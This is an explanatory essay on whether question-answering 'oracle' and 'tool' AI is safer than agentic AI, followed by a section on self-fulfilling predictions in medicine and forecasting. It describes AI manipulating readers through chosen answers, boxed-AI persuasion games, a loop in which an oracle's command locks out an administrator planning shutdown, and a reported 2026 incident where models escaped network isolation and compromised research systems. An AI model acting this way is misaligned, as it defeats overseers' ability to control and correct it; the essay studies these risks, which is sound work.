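# The safety of oracle AI and the limits of asking it to justify its answers

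## What are an oracle, a tool and an agent?

An oracle AI is an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. It replies with text or a number, and people decide what to do with the reply. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 2000s as a way to benefit from a machine far more capable than any human without letting it act on its own. A tool AI is similar. It computes results and displays them for a person to use, much as a route planner shows a route and leaves the driving to the driver. Both differ from an agent, which chooses its outputs for the outcomes they will bring about.

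The safety case for oracles and tools rests on that difference. The main objection is that answers also affect the world. People read them, believe them and act on them, so a system trained to give accurate answers might score better by changing what happens than by predicting it. An obvious safeguard is to demand a justification, meaning the reasons an oracle gives with its answer, so that somebody can check them before anyone acts on the answer. The first problem with this safeguard is that those reasons may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

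### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The wiki entry LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, on a forum that hosted much of this debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With two colleagues at Oxford he also supplied the usual definition: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, describe an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Stuart Armstrong gives a more physical picture in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where the oracle is a confined machine with no manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. (Computability theory has its own, older use of the word, as Arbital's *Oracle* points out. There an oracle is a hypothetical device that solves a given class of problems in a single step, and nobody proposes to build one.)

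Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles with two other types of AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, pursuing objectives that may reach far into the future. If a new disease appeared, an oracle would describe a treatment if asked, a genie would manufacture one on command, and a sovereign with the general task of protecting public health would start work without any request.

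Weak versions of all three already exist. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gave pocket calculators and search engines as examples of oracles, industrial robots as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Grace remarks that even an AI with an ordinary office job and no ambition to control the world would be a sovereign.

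The types overlap. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom holds that genies and sovereigns differ only slightly, and that each type could more or less emulate the others, so all of them can ultimately achieve the same things. An oracle that writes out a complete plan has done most of a genie's work if somebody is willing to follow the plan. The types do differ in how people keep control of them. Bostrom suggests that anyone who intends to confine a genie very tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

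Grace proposes sorting the types by how far a system acts on a set of preferences and how far humans have a continuing say in what it does. A sovereign scores high on preferences and low on human say. Oracles have no fixed position, because an oracle could be a tool with no preferences or a full agent with its own plans whose builders have restricted it to a text channel. Bostrom's definition allows for both, and much of the early argument about oracles came from people who had different kinds in mind.

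### Why Karnofsky separated tools from oracles

The idea of tool AI grew out of a conversation in May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the programmer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The transcript and the emails that followed appear as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Karnofsky could not see why a very capable machine had to act at all, when it could work like Google Maps. He illustrated this with a short program that goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, and scores that outcome against what the user has asked for. The program then reports the highest-scoring action to the user but does not carry it out.

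At that point Karnofsky still counted his machine as an oracle. When Tallinn relayed Bostrom's three classes to him, from a book then in preparation, he answered that he had been thinking of it as "a form of Oracle". A year later he drew a line between the two, in a critique of the institute, one part of which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). He described an agent as a program with two steps:

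1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D.
2. Execute A.

A tool takes the same first step. Its second step is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what A would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions scored well.

Karnofsky thought that the oracles in the institute's writings differed from tools. He read them as systems with an explicit utility function (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, which the system works to maximise), probably not one that people would endorse, "trapped in a box" and held there by force. He cited *Thinking inside the box* as one example. He knew that an oracle could also mean a system whose careful designers give it a utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully, but he expected that to be about as hard as building a wholly benevolent AI. He thought a tool needs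 neither the box nor the wish, because it contains nothing that has to be restrained or made willing to help.

Karnofsky was partly right about the literature. Armstrong does study how to box a potentially unfriendly superintelligence, but he also looks for motivations that would lead the system to stay in the box and answer truthfully. He expects more progress there than from better boxes, so his oracle is not always held against its will. Both readings assume that the oracle is an agent, and here Karnofsky had a point that others also came to make. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that studies of superintelligent systems had typically centred on a rational, utility-directed agent.

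Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Instead of adopting the term "tool", he called Karnofsky's machine a "planning Oracle", an oracle whose answers are plans. Later writers have used both terms for this design. It is least confusing to use "oracle" only to describe the limit that designers place on a system's effects. A system can then be both an oracle and an agent, as is a goal-driven machine that can only send text.

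### Channel, reward and choice

When people argue over these names, they often conflate what a system can do, what its trainers reward, and whether it chooses its outputs for their effects. These three properties can vary independently.

What a system can do depends on its output channel. Armstrong's strictest oracle may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", while a looser one may give a probability to three significant figures. The fewer answers a system can choose from, the longer it would need to persuade the people overseeing it. Armstrong acknowledges that a narrow channel does not prevent manipulation through the content of the answers. For example, if a government asks whether a dam will hold, a single "no" can lead it to evacuate the valley below.

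The channel also depends on what people connect to the system. Tallinn argued to Karnofsky that somebody could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor and carries out its answers. In his example, the queries are about which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The predictor would be unchanged, but the combination would be a genie or a sovereign. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably possible, but he worried more about a human user with bad intentions.

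In many kinds of training, a procedure gives each output a number, called a reward, and then adjusts the system to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Two oracles with the same text box can be trained on very different rewards. One may be rewarded for answers that prove correct, another for answers that users rate as helpful, and a third for the profit of a firm that follows its advice. Tallinn also noted that a goal can be implicit: an oracle may in effect maximise the probability that its answer is true, though nobody wrote that down as its goal.

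Whether a system is an agent depends on how it picks its output. Karnofsky's program ranks actions by their consequences, but these are the user's actions, such as turning left at the bridge. It displays the best one without considering what the display itself might cause. If it instead ranked possible displays by what would happen once the user had read each one, it would be an agent, even if its screen and scoring formula stayed the same.

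Yudkowsky's reply suggests that this change could occur in the last line of the program, which reports to the user. If the designers want the report to leave the user well informed, he argued, the formal instruction would be something like to model the user, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. The aim is benign, but the system is now choosing its outputs for their effect on the user. Not every tool must work this way. A fixed template that prints the route and the travel time has no model of the user. The argument applies when a result is too complicated for a template, which is also when people would most want a very capable machine.

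In this debate, manipulation means choosing an answer for its effect on the reader or the world rather than for its truth. It does not require conscious intent or a false statement. A system can manipulate by choosing whichever of several true answers will influence the reader in a particular way.

### How to reward an honest forecast

The LessWrong entry cites Luke Muehlhauser's division of oracles without goals into advisors, question-answerers and predictors. Advisors tell people what they ought to do, and predictors use a body of data to assign probabilities to future data. Predictors are the easiest to study mathematically because anyone can grade a forecast once the outcome is known, although it is difficult to find a grading method that rewards honesty.

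If a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to what happened, it can expect a higher score by exaggerating. For example, a forecaster that believes rain has a 70% chance expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points if it says 70%, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 points if it says 100%.

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts under which honest reporting scores best on average, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The standard example is the logarithmic score, which awards the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who had called the actual event nearly impossible receives a very large penalty. If the forecaster believes the chance is p and announces q, its expected score is

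p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

For the forecaster who believes 70%, three announcements compare as follows.

| Announced chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

Overclaiming raises the score a little if it rains and lowers it a lot if it does not. A forecast of 70% has a better expected score than any other forecast, including the other two considered here. The expected score peaks where its slope with respect to q is zero, which is where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). The only solution is q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes.

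The Brier score is another proper rule. It is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance will score 0.21 on average by honestly announcing 70%, and 0.25 by announcing 90%, if that belief is right.

The proof assumes that p, the chance of rain, stays the same as q, the announced chance, varies. This is safe for rain because forecasts don't affect the weather, but they can affect what people do. Suppose that an agency announces the chance q that filling stations will run dry this week, that drivers respond by filling their tanks, and that the true chance after the announcement is 0.2 + 0.5q. If the agency announces 70%, the true chance becomes 55%, so the announcement is wrong. If it announces 40%, the true chance is also 40%.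 That number is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

The agency can no longer work out the true chance before reporting it, because the chance depends on the report. The guarantee that honesty scores best no longer applies, since it assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. What does a reward for accuracy encourage in this case?

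## Why might an AI that only answers be safer than one that acts?

The case that an oracle is safer than an agent has three premises:

1. A system becomes dangerous by pursuing outcomes. Money, information and freedom from interference help with almost any outcome, so a system that pursues one has a reason to acquire them.
2. A system that only answers questions pursues no outcome, so it has no such reason.
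3. A person stands between the answer and any action, and can refuse to act.

An AI whose task is to raise a company's profits will earn more with a larger budget and wider access to the company's accounts, and will earn nothing once somebody switches it off. Plans that prevent shutdown therefore score higher, so nobody has to program the AI to resist it.

An oracle that fits the argument has two separate protections, its lack of goals and its reader's judgment. A careful reader may still reject its advice if it turns out to have a goal after all, and an oracle without goals will at least not exploit a careless reader. Critics have attacked both protections.

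### Karnofsky's argument from Google Maps

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, based his case for tools on Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another. Karnofsky argued that the program as a whole doesn't maximize any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody. It may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong option first, but this is an ordinary error that the user can correct.

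He thought nearly all software worked this way or easily could. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its top answers with a score for each.

A forum post, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates what the human check adds. Somebody asks an AI to "prevent human suffering", and it comes up with two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would show both, so the person could discard the first.

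Karnofsky compared tools with the institute's plan to build an agent whose utility function matched human values so well that people could safely release it. He put the chance of a disastrous result from that plan above 90%, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. He admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and releasing an all-powerful agent allows no second attempt. A tool would let people inspect its reasoning and run experiments, including tests of any utility function they later meant to give an agent.

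Karnofsky also answered several objections. Some people expected advanced AI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would inevitably be an agent. Karnofsky replied that the self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others pointed out that a tool might have to gather data, which is a kind of action. His tool treats its existing data as fixed, and if more data would help, it tells the user what to collect and why. He added that people could stop reviewing some of these steps once experience had shown them to be reliable. That is sensible engineering, but each skipped review removes the person on whom the third premise depends.

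The last objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security against such people. This is a fair reply to a charity asking for money to develop those theories, but it does not settle whether cautious people would also come to prefer agents.

### Why Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called oracles safer but not safe

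Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded more cautiously in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Unlike Karnofsky, they didn't rely on the oracle having no goals. Armstrong gives the reasons in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs.

An AI with access to a factory has countless ways to escape human control that a sealed machine with a text channel lacks. People can also agree more easily on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an autonomous AI different values, and any of those sets of values would take a very long description to specify. But they would all accept the same specification for an oracle, which is to stay in the box and answer accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle is many orders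 of magnitude easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, though he warns against taking the estimate too literally.

Persuasion worries him most. Yudkowsky had run experiments in which he played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. In three of five games, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. Five games for small stakes cannot establish how often a real oracle would succeed, but they show that a person whose only job is to refuse may give in, even to a human.

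Armstrong therefore wants further safeguards, such as checking a random selection of answers. People must make the selection after the oracle has answered, since an oracle that could predict which answers they would check might behave differently on those questions. If they checked 1,000 answers and the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. So if they find none, they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate just under 0.3% still means nearly 300 bad answers in 100,000, and one of those could be catastrophic. Armstrong's version also assumes that people ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, so it is least useful for the questions they can't solve without an oracle.

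### Does a powerful answering system need goals?

Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of a machine that "just answers questions" before Karnofsky's critique. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick one good answer out of an enormous number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, and pointed out that existing tools also search hard for good answers. He was right that searching is not enough to make a system an agent. A route planner, for example, searches among roads without having any goal about where the driver ends up.

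Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky was stronger because it examined the proposed program part by part. The program goes through every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even for a Rubik's Cube, mathematicians and programmers needed decades to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to discover the structure of the problem and write new software to exploit it. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to surpass human experts would have to do original research and write its own programs, so it would have little in common with a route finder that follows a fixed procedure.

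The human check also becomes harder as the answers improve. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an oracle proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. When people ask why, they cannot even verify for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. When a problem is easier to check than to solve, the person keeps real control. Otherwise, they must take the answer on trust or run an experiment.

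Designers could try to fix this by rewarding answers that people understand and that prove correct. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the oracle replies that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer has removed the disease at no cost, and it proves correct because it caused the death it predicted. If the designers instead rewarded good results, the oracle might earn rewards by telling patients something false that led them to act well.

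Another reader suggested a fix: the program could make its plans for an imaginary user who always follows instructions exactly, then show the best plan to the real user. Deceiving the imaginary user would gain nothing, because a direct instruction would always work. The plan might still be terrible, such as an instruction to take drugs if the aim were to make the user happy, but the real user would see that and could refuse. This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, and Yudkowsky's examples don't apply to it because the program never predicts how the real user will respond.

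Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers had repeatedly made machines with alien inner workings useful and comprehensible, again citing Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support the comparison. He pointed instead to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anybody would struggle to work out why it had made a particular prediction. Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky on this point, writing in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve.

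### Branwen's argument that agents outcompete tools

Even a perfectly safe tool AI protects nobody if people use agents instead. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are more useful and learn better.

The argument from usefulness starts with the time that human review takes. Suppose a task takes an hour of machine work and ten minutes of review. Dropping the review saves a seventh of the total time, which may not be worth the risk. If the machine becomes sixty times faster, the task takes 11 minutes, ten of which are review, and dropping the review makes it eleven times faster. The faster the machine becomes, the more time its owner saves, proportionally, by removing the person. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most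 double the speed of decisions.

Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play in teams with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. According to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games by about 2007, and people now mostly prepare the openings.

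Yudkowsky had already disputed Karnofsky's claim that software is naturally a tool. He noted that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without their owners' approval. People notice the programs that present them with choices and overlook the many that simply act.

Branwen's more ambitious argument, based on learning, is that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can always decline to act and only report, and can do better when acting helps. The best agent should therefore match or beat the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring.

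Choosing which data to learn from can make learning far more effective. For example, engineers might want to find the temperature at which a plastic softens, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if they always tested the midpoint of the remaining range. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict moves in recorded human games and then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

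These examples support less than the essay's title suggests. Branwen counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process further as an action, but a system can make that choice and still only display a result. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a simulated game. Only some of the choices he describes, such as ordering a laboratory test, affect anything outside the computer, and Karnofsky's tool could propose those to a person. The learning argument shows that a system that makes no choices will be weak, but not that a strong system must act on the world once people are using it. The argument from usefulness is more convincing because it applies even when tool and agent are equally intelligent. Branwen notes that Drexler disagrees and expects narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

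### How a loop turns an oracle into an agent

If people do want an agent, they need very little besides an oracle. Tallinn's "master" program, which repeatedly queries a predictor and carries out its answers, is the general recipe. Suppose that a company wants its website to stay online, and an engineer writes a short program that does the following:

1. Send the oracle a description of the current situation and ask which command would make the website most likely to stay online this month.
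2. Receive the oracle's reply, which is a single command.
3. Run that command on the company's server.
4. Add the result to the description and return to step 1.

The oracle still only answers questions, but the combination is an agent.

The loop may also seek power. If the administrator plans to take the server down for repairs, the correct answer to the question in step 1 could be a command that locks the administrator out. The oracle needs no preference about the website to give that answer, because the preference is in the question. The administrator would probably reject the command if it appeared on a screen, but in the loop it runs without anyone reading it first.

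The engineer could restrict the list of commands, limit the number of rounds or require approval for risky steps. These precautions are useful, but they depend on whoever writes the loop, whom the oracle's designers may never meet. Approval can also become a formality. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* mocked the idea by imagining a tool that works out how to bring peace on earth and prompts its user to press Enter. The commenter implies that two years later humanity is gone.

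### Misuse and dependence

An oracle can do great harm without any loop if the wrong person asks the questions. Branwen quotes a warning from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that an oracle working exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, perhaps enough for a decisive advantage over everyone else. The operator might have no legitimate claim to that power, and might be harmed by using it.

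Armstrong's point about specification makes this worse. A safe oracle is easier to define because its builders don't have to put anyone's values into it, but that also means it would serve a tyrant as accurately as a public health service. An agent with good values might refuse a harmful order, but nobody knew how to build one reliably, which was Karnofsky's complaint against the institute. An obedient agent would give its operator the same power as an oracle, and sooner. The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to control who may ask an oracle questions and which ones it will answer, but not a reason to build an obedient agent instead.

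Dependence on an oracle develops more slowly and does not require anyone to intend harm. Armstrong warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy or to society that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. Branwen describes the same process on a smaller scale. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, until they follow it as unthinkingly as drivers following GPS directions and lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake.

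Random checks are the obvious remedy, and an organisation can require them even when its staff have come to trust the system. But it must keep paying people to practise work that the oracle does faster, so that they can still do the checking. It must also be able to manage without the oracle for a while. A hospital that has closed its diagnostic department is free to reject the oracle's diagnoses, but it can't make its own.

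### How the 2012 forecast has fared

Karnofsky made a forecast as well as a safety argument, writing that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how a smarter-than-human machine would work. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, and he suspected that intelligence itself consists of separable steps, in which a system considers and scores actions before anything carries one out.

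By 2016, Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. It seemed to him that with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. In a shorter summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) added that he was not certain he had been right to change his views on AI risk and related questions.

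The chat models of 2023 seemed to revive the original forecast, because they could discuss almost any subject but, in their basic form, only produced text for a person to read. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked how the two sides had done after eleven years, and readers disagreed. One credited Karnofsky with foreseeing such systems early but thought Branwen was winning, since developers were rushing to turn them into agents. Another thought both sides were fairly wrong, because the models were far more general than the supporters of tools had expected and yet hardly agents at all.

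By autumn 2026 the leading developers were deploying their models as agents that write and run software and operate other programs for their users. Branwen's prediction about demand has held up well. Karnofsky was partly right about separability, since the same model can answer a question in a chat window or work through a long task, depending on the software around it. But that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

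Some of these agents have reached systems they weren't authorised to enter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. Its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was an internal research prototype. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated the prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face.

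The incident is good evidence that capable agents can exceed their instructions, and that a box with a computer network inside it can leak. It is much weaker evidence about oracles, because these models could run code, while an oracle confined to a text channel would have had no direct way to attack a server. The commercial success of agents is not evidence against the safety of oracles either, since people often choose a faster product over a safer one. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio are still trying to build predictors that have no goals of their own.

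The case for oracles therefore depends on the effects of their answers once people read them, and even Google Maps is a less reassuring example than Karnofsky supposed. Branwen points out that drivers are meant to follow its directions. When enough of them do, the traffic changes, and a route that was quickest when the program displayed it may be jammed by the time they arrive.

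## Do predictions change what they predict?

The prediction about the jammed route is performative, meaning that publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. It is also self-defeating, because the drivers who act on it make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example.

A forecast that a bank will fail can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because somebody made it. If depositors believe the forecast, they hurry to withdraw their money, and a bank that has lent most of it out cannot pay them all. A forecast that the bank would survive might have been just as correct, because depositors would then have left their money in the bank.

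Many predictions do not affect what they predict. King and Mertens (2023) write in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a prediction is self-fulfilling only if somebody finds it credible and acts on it, and the action then brings about the predicted outcome.

Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true, depending on what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. One estimates how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. Staff give high-risk patients extra care, and if this works, the patients stay at home and the forecast turns out wrong. The other estimates the risk of death. Doctors may respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast.

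Even a random prediction can come true in this way. King and Mertens describe a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had shown these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warned against overstating the size of such effects.

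### Experiments with an AI that claimed to predict people

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people behave differently when they think an AI has predicted their choice. Its four online studies had 1,305 participants in total, and most of the studies used a task based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory.

Each participant saw two boxes and could take both or only box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The experimenters explained that the prediction had already determined the contents, but revealed the prediction only after the choice. Whatever box B held, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking box B alone. Giving up the dollar makes sense only to someone who treats their choice as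 evidence of what the AI had predicted.

The first two studies compared the supposed AI with a random device that filled box B. The third replaced the boxes with written scenarios, such as one in which a candidate decides whether to decline a job interview because another employer may have predicted that the candidate would accept it.

| Study | Condition | Share giving up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
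| 1 (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 (601 people) | Random generator, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| | AI, no conversation beforehand | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a short chat | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI | 26.7% |
| | Human expert | 36.6% |

The experimenters fixed the "predictions" themselves, without using an AI, and gave participants no information about the system's accuracy. The system's supposed authority was enough to change participants' choices, although the third study suggests that a human expert has at least as much authority.

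In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. For 100 of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only box B, and for the other 101, that they would take both boxes. The share who took only box B stayed roughly stable in the first group but fell to 30.6% by the last round in the other group. That was still twice the 15.3% in the second study's random condition.

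The 30.6% covers everyone in the group, including people who had taken both boxes in earlier rounds and so had seen correct predictions. Nobody had seen more than four results when making the fifth choice. Naito and Shirado therefore overstate the figure when they describe it as a response that survived five consecutive failures by the AI. The 15.3% comes from people who played only once, so comparing the two figures cannot separate a lasting belief in the AI from the effects of playing repeatedly.

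Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. In one sense it is, because predicting "both" left box B empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing, while anyone who took both earned $1. People could learn from their earnings to do what the AI had predicted without trusting the AI, and participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout.

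The experiments are good evidence that people act differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. They are weaker evidence that a published forecast makes people more likely to do what it predicts, because participants chose before seeing the prediction. Some who took only box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. The stakes were also only a few dollars, whereas in medicine a forecast can determine whether treatment continues.

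### A prognosis that confirms itself

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on predicting recovery from coma, describes a hypothetical 62-year-old patient called Hans who has a cardiac arrest. Doctors restart his heart, but he remains unconscious, and tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage. His doctors expect he will never regain a life he would value. They agree with his family to withdraw life support, and he dies.

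The article accepts that this may be a reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because Hans would have died after the withdrawal whether or not he could have recovered. His death goes into the records as another case in which poor test results preceded a poor outcome.

When a prediction doesn't match the outcome, somebody will normally look for the fault. A self-fulfilling prediction matches the outcome even when the reasoning behind it was bad, so nobody has that reason to look. King and Mertens call this the absence of an error signal.

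They illustrate the difference with police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random, but nobody knows. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they notice and record more crime, so the forecasts seem right. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard patrols fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. Her crime figures don't match the forecasts, so she has a reason to investigate. The first captain may trust the system more. If its developers add this captain's figures to their data, they will train later versions on the effects of earlier forecasts.

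For the same reason, it is hard to establish how often doctors make Hans's kind of mistake. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate it in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They studied 2,391 patients who had been comatose after cardiac arrest at a single centre. For 1,431 of these, the outcome with full treatment was unknown, because they had died after doctors withdrew life support, or had died of organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed these cases, and each specialist independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

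In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the patient's chance of recovery at 1% or more, which is a low threshold. All the experts on a case put the chance at 1% or more in only 15.9%. In 14.2%, at least one expert put it at 10% or more. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their estimates are opinions about recoveries that nobody could observe, but they suggest that a minority of the patients had a real chance.

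Other evidence is more reassuring. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on a hospital that usually waited at least a week and combined several kinds of test before withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor findings. The researchers followed them over the long term and saw no unexpected late recovery, so they thought a self-fulfilling prophecy unlikely under their procedure. These patients are the best available check on the prognosis, though doctors and families did not choose at random whom to keep on life support.

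However, doctors don't always wait for a clear prognosis. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found in another hospital's records that almost all deaths from brain injury followed the withdrawal of care. Doctors had also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

### How a harmful model can look more accurate

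Judging a prediction model on many patients at once, as hospitals usually do, doesn't solve the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. Radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

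To see what happens to the model's score, suppose the two groups are the same size, the hospital used to treat everyone, and radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Model's survival forecast | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

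A common measure of a medical model is its discrimination, the chance that it gives a better forecast to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has halved survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, which makes the gap between the groups easier to predict.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under simple conditions, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised discrimination by more than 0.1, even with a treatment that was beneficial on average. A useful model can also score worse after deployment, as when doctors treat the patients at highest risk and save many of them. A hospital that monitors only discrimination might therefore keep the harmful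 model and withdraw the useful one.

Calibration is a stricter check. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. The cancer model fails this test after deployment, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes at all. But the hospital could respond by retraining the model on its new records, which would include the harm. The new forecast for fast-growing tumours would be 20%, doctors would continue to withhold treatment, and the model would be calibrated from then on.

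### Passing every calibration test without explaining anything

Economists have long asked whether a public forecast can stay accurate once people react to it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people may respond in ways that falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, without knowing in advance how people will react.

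Perdomo's calibration tests require a forecaster's errors to average out to nearly zero, both overall and when an examiner gives extra weight to particular groups of people or ranges of forecasts. But he constructs a case in which a forecaster passes these tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

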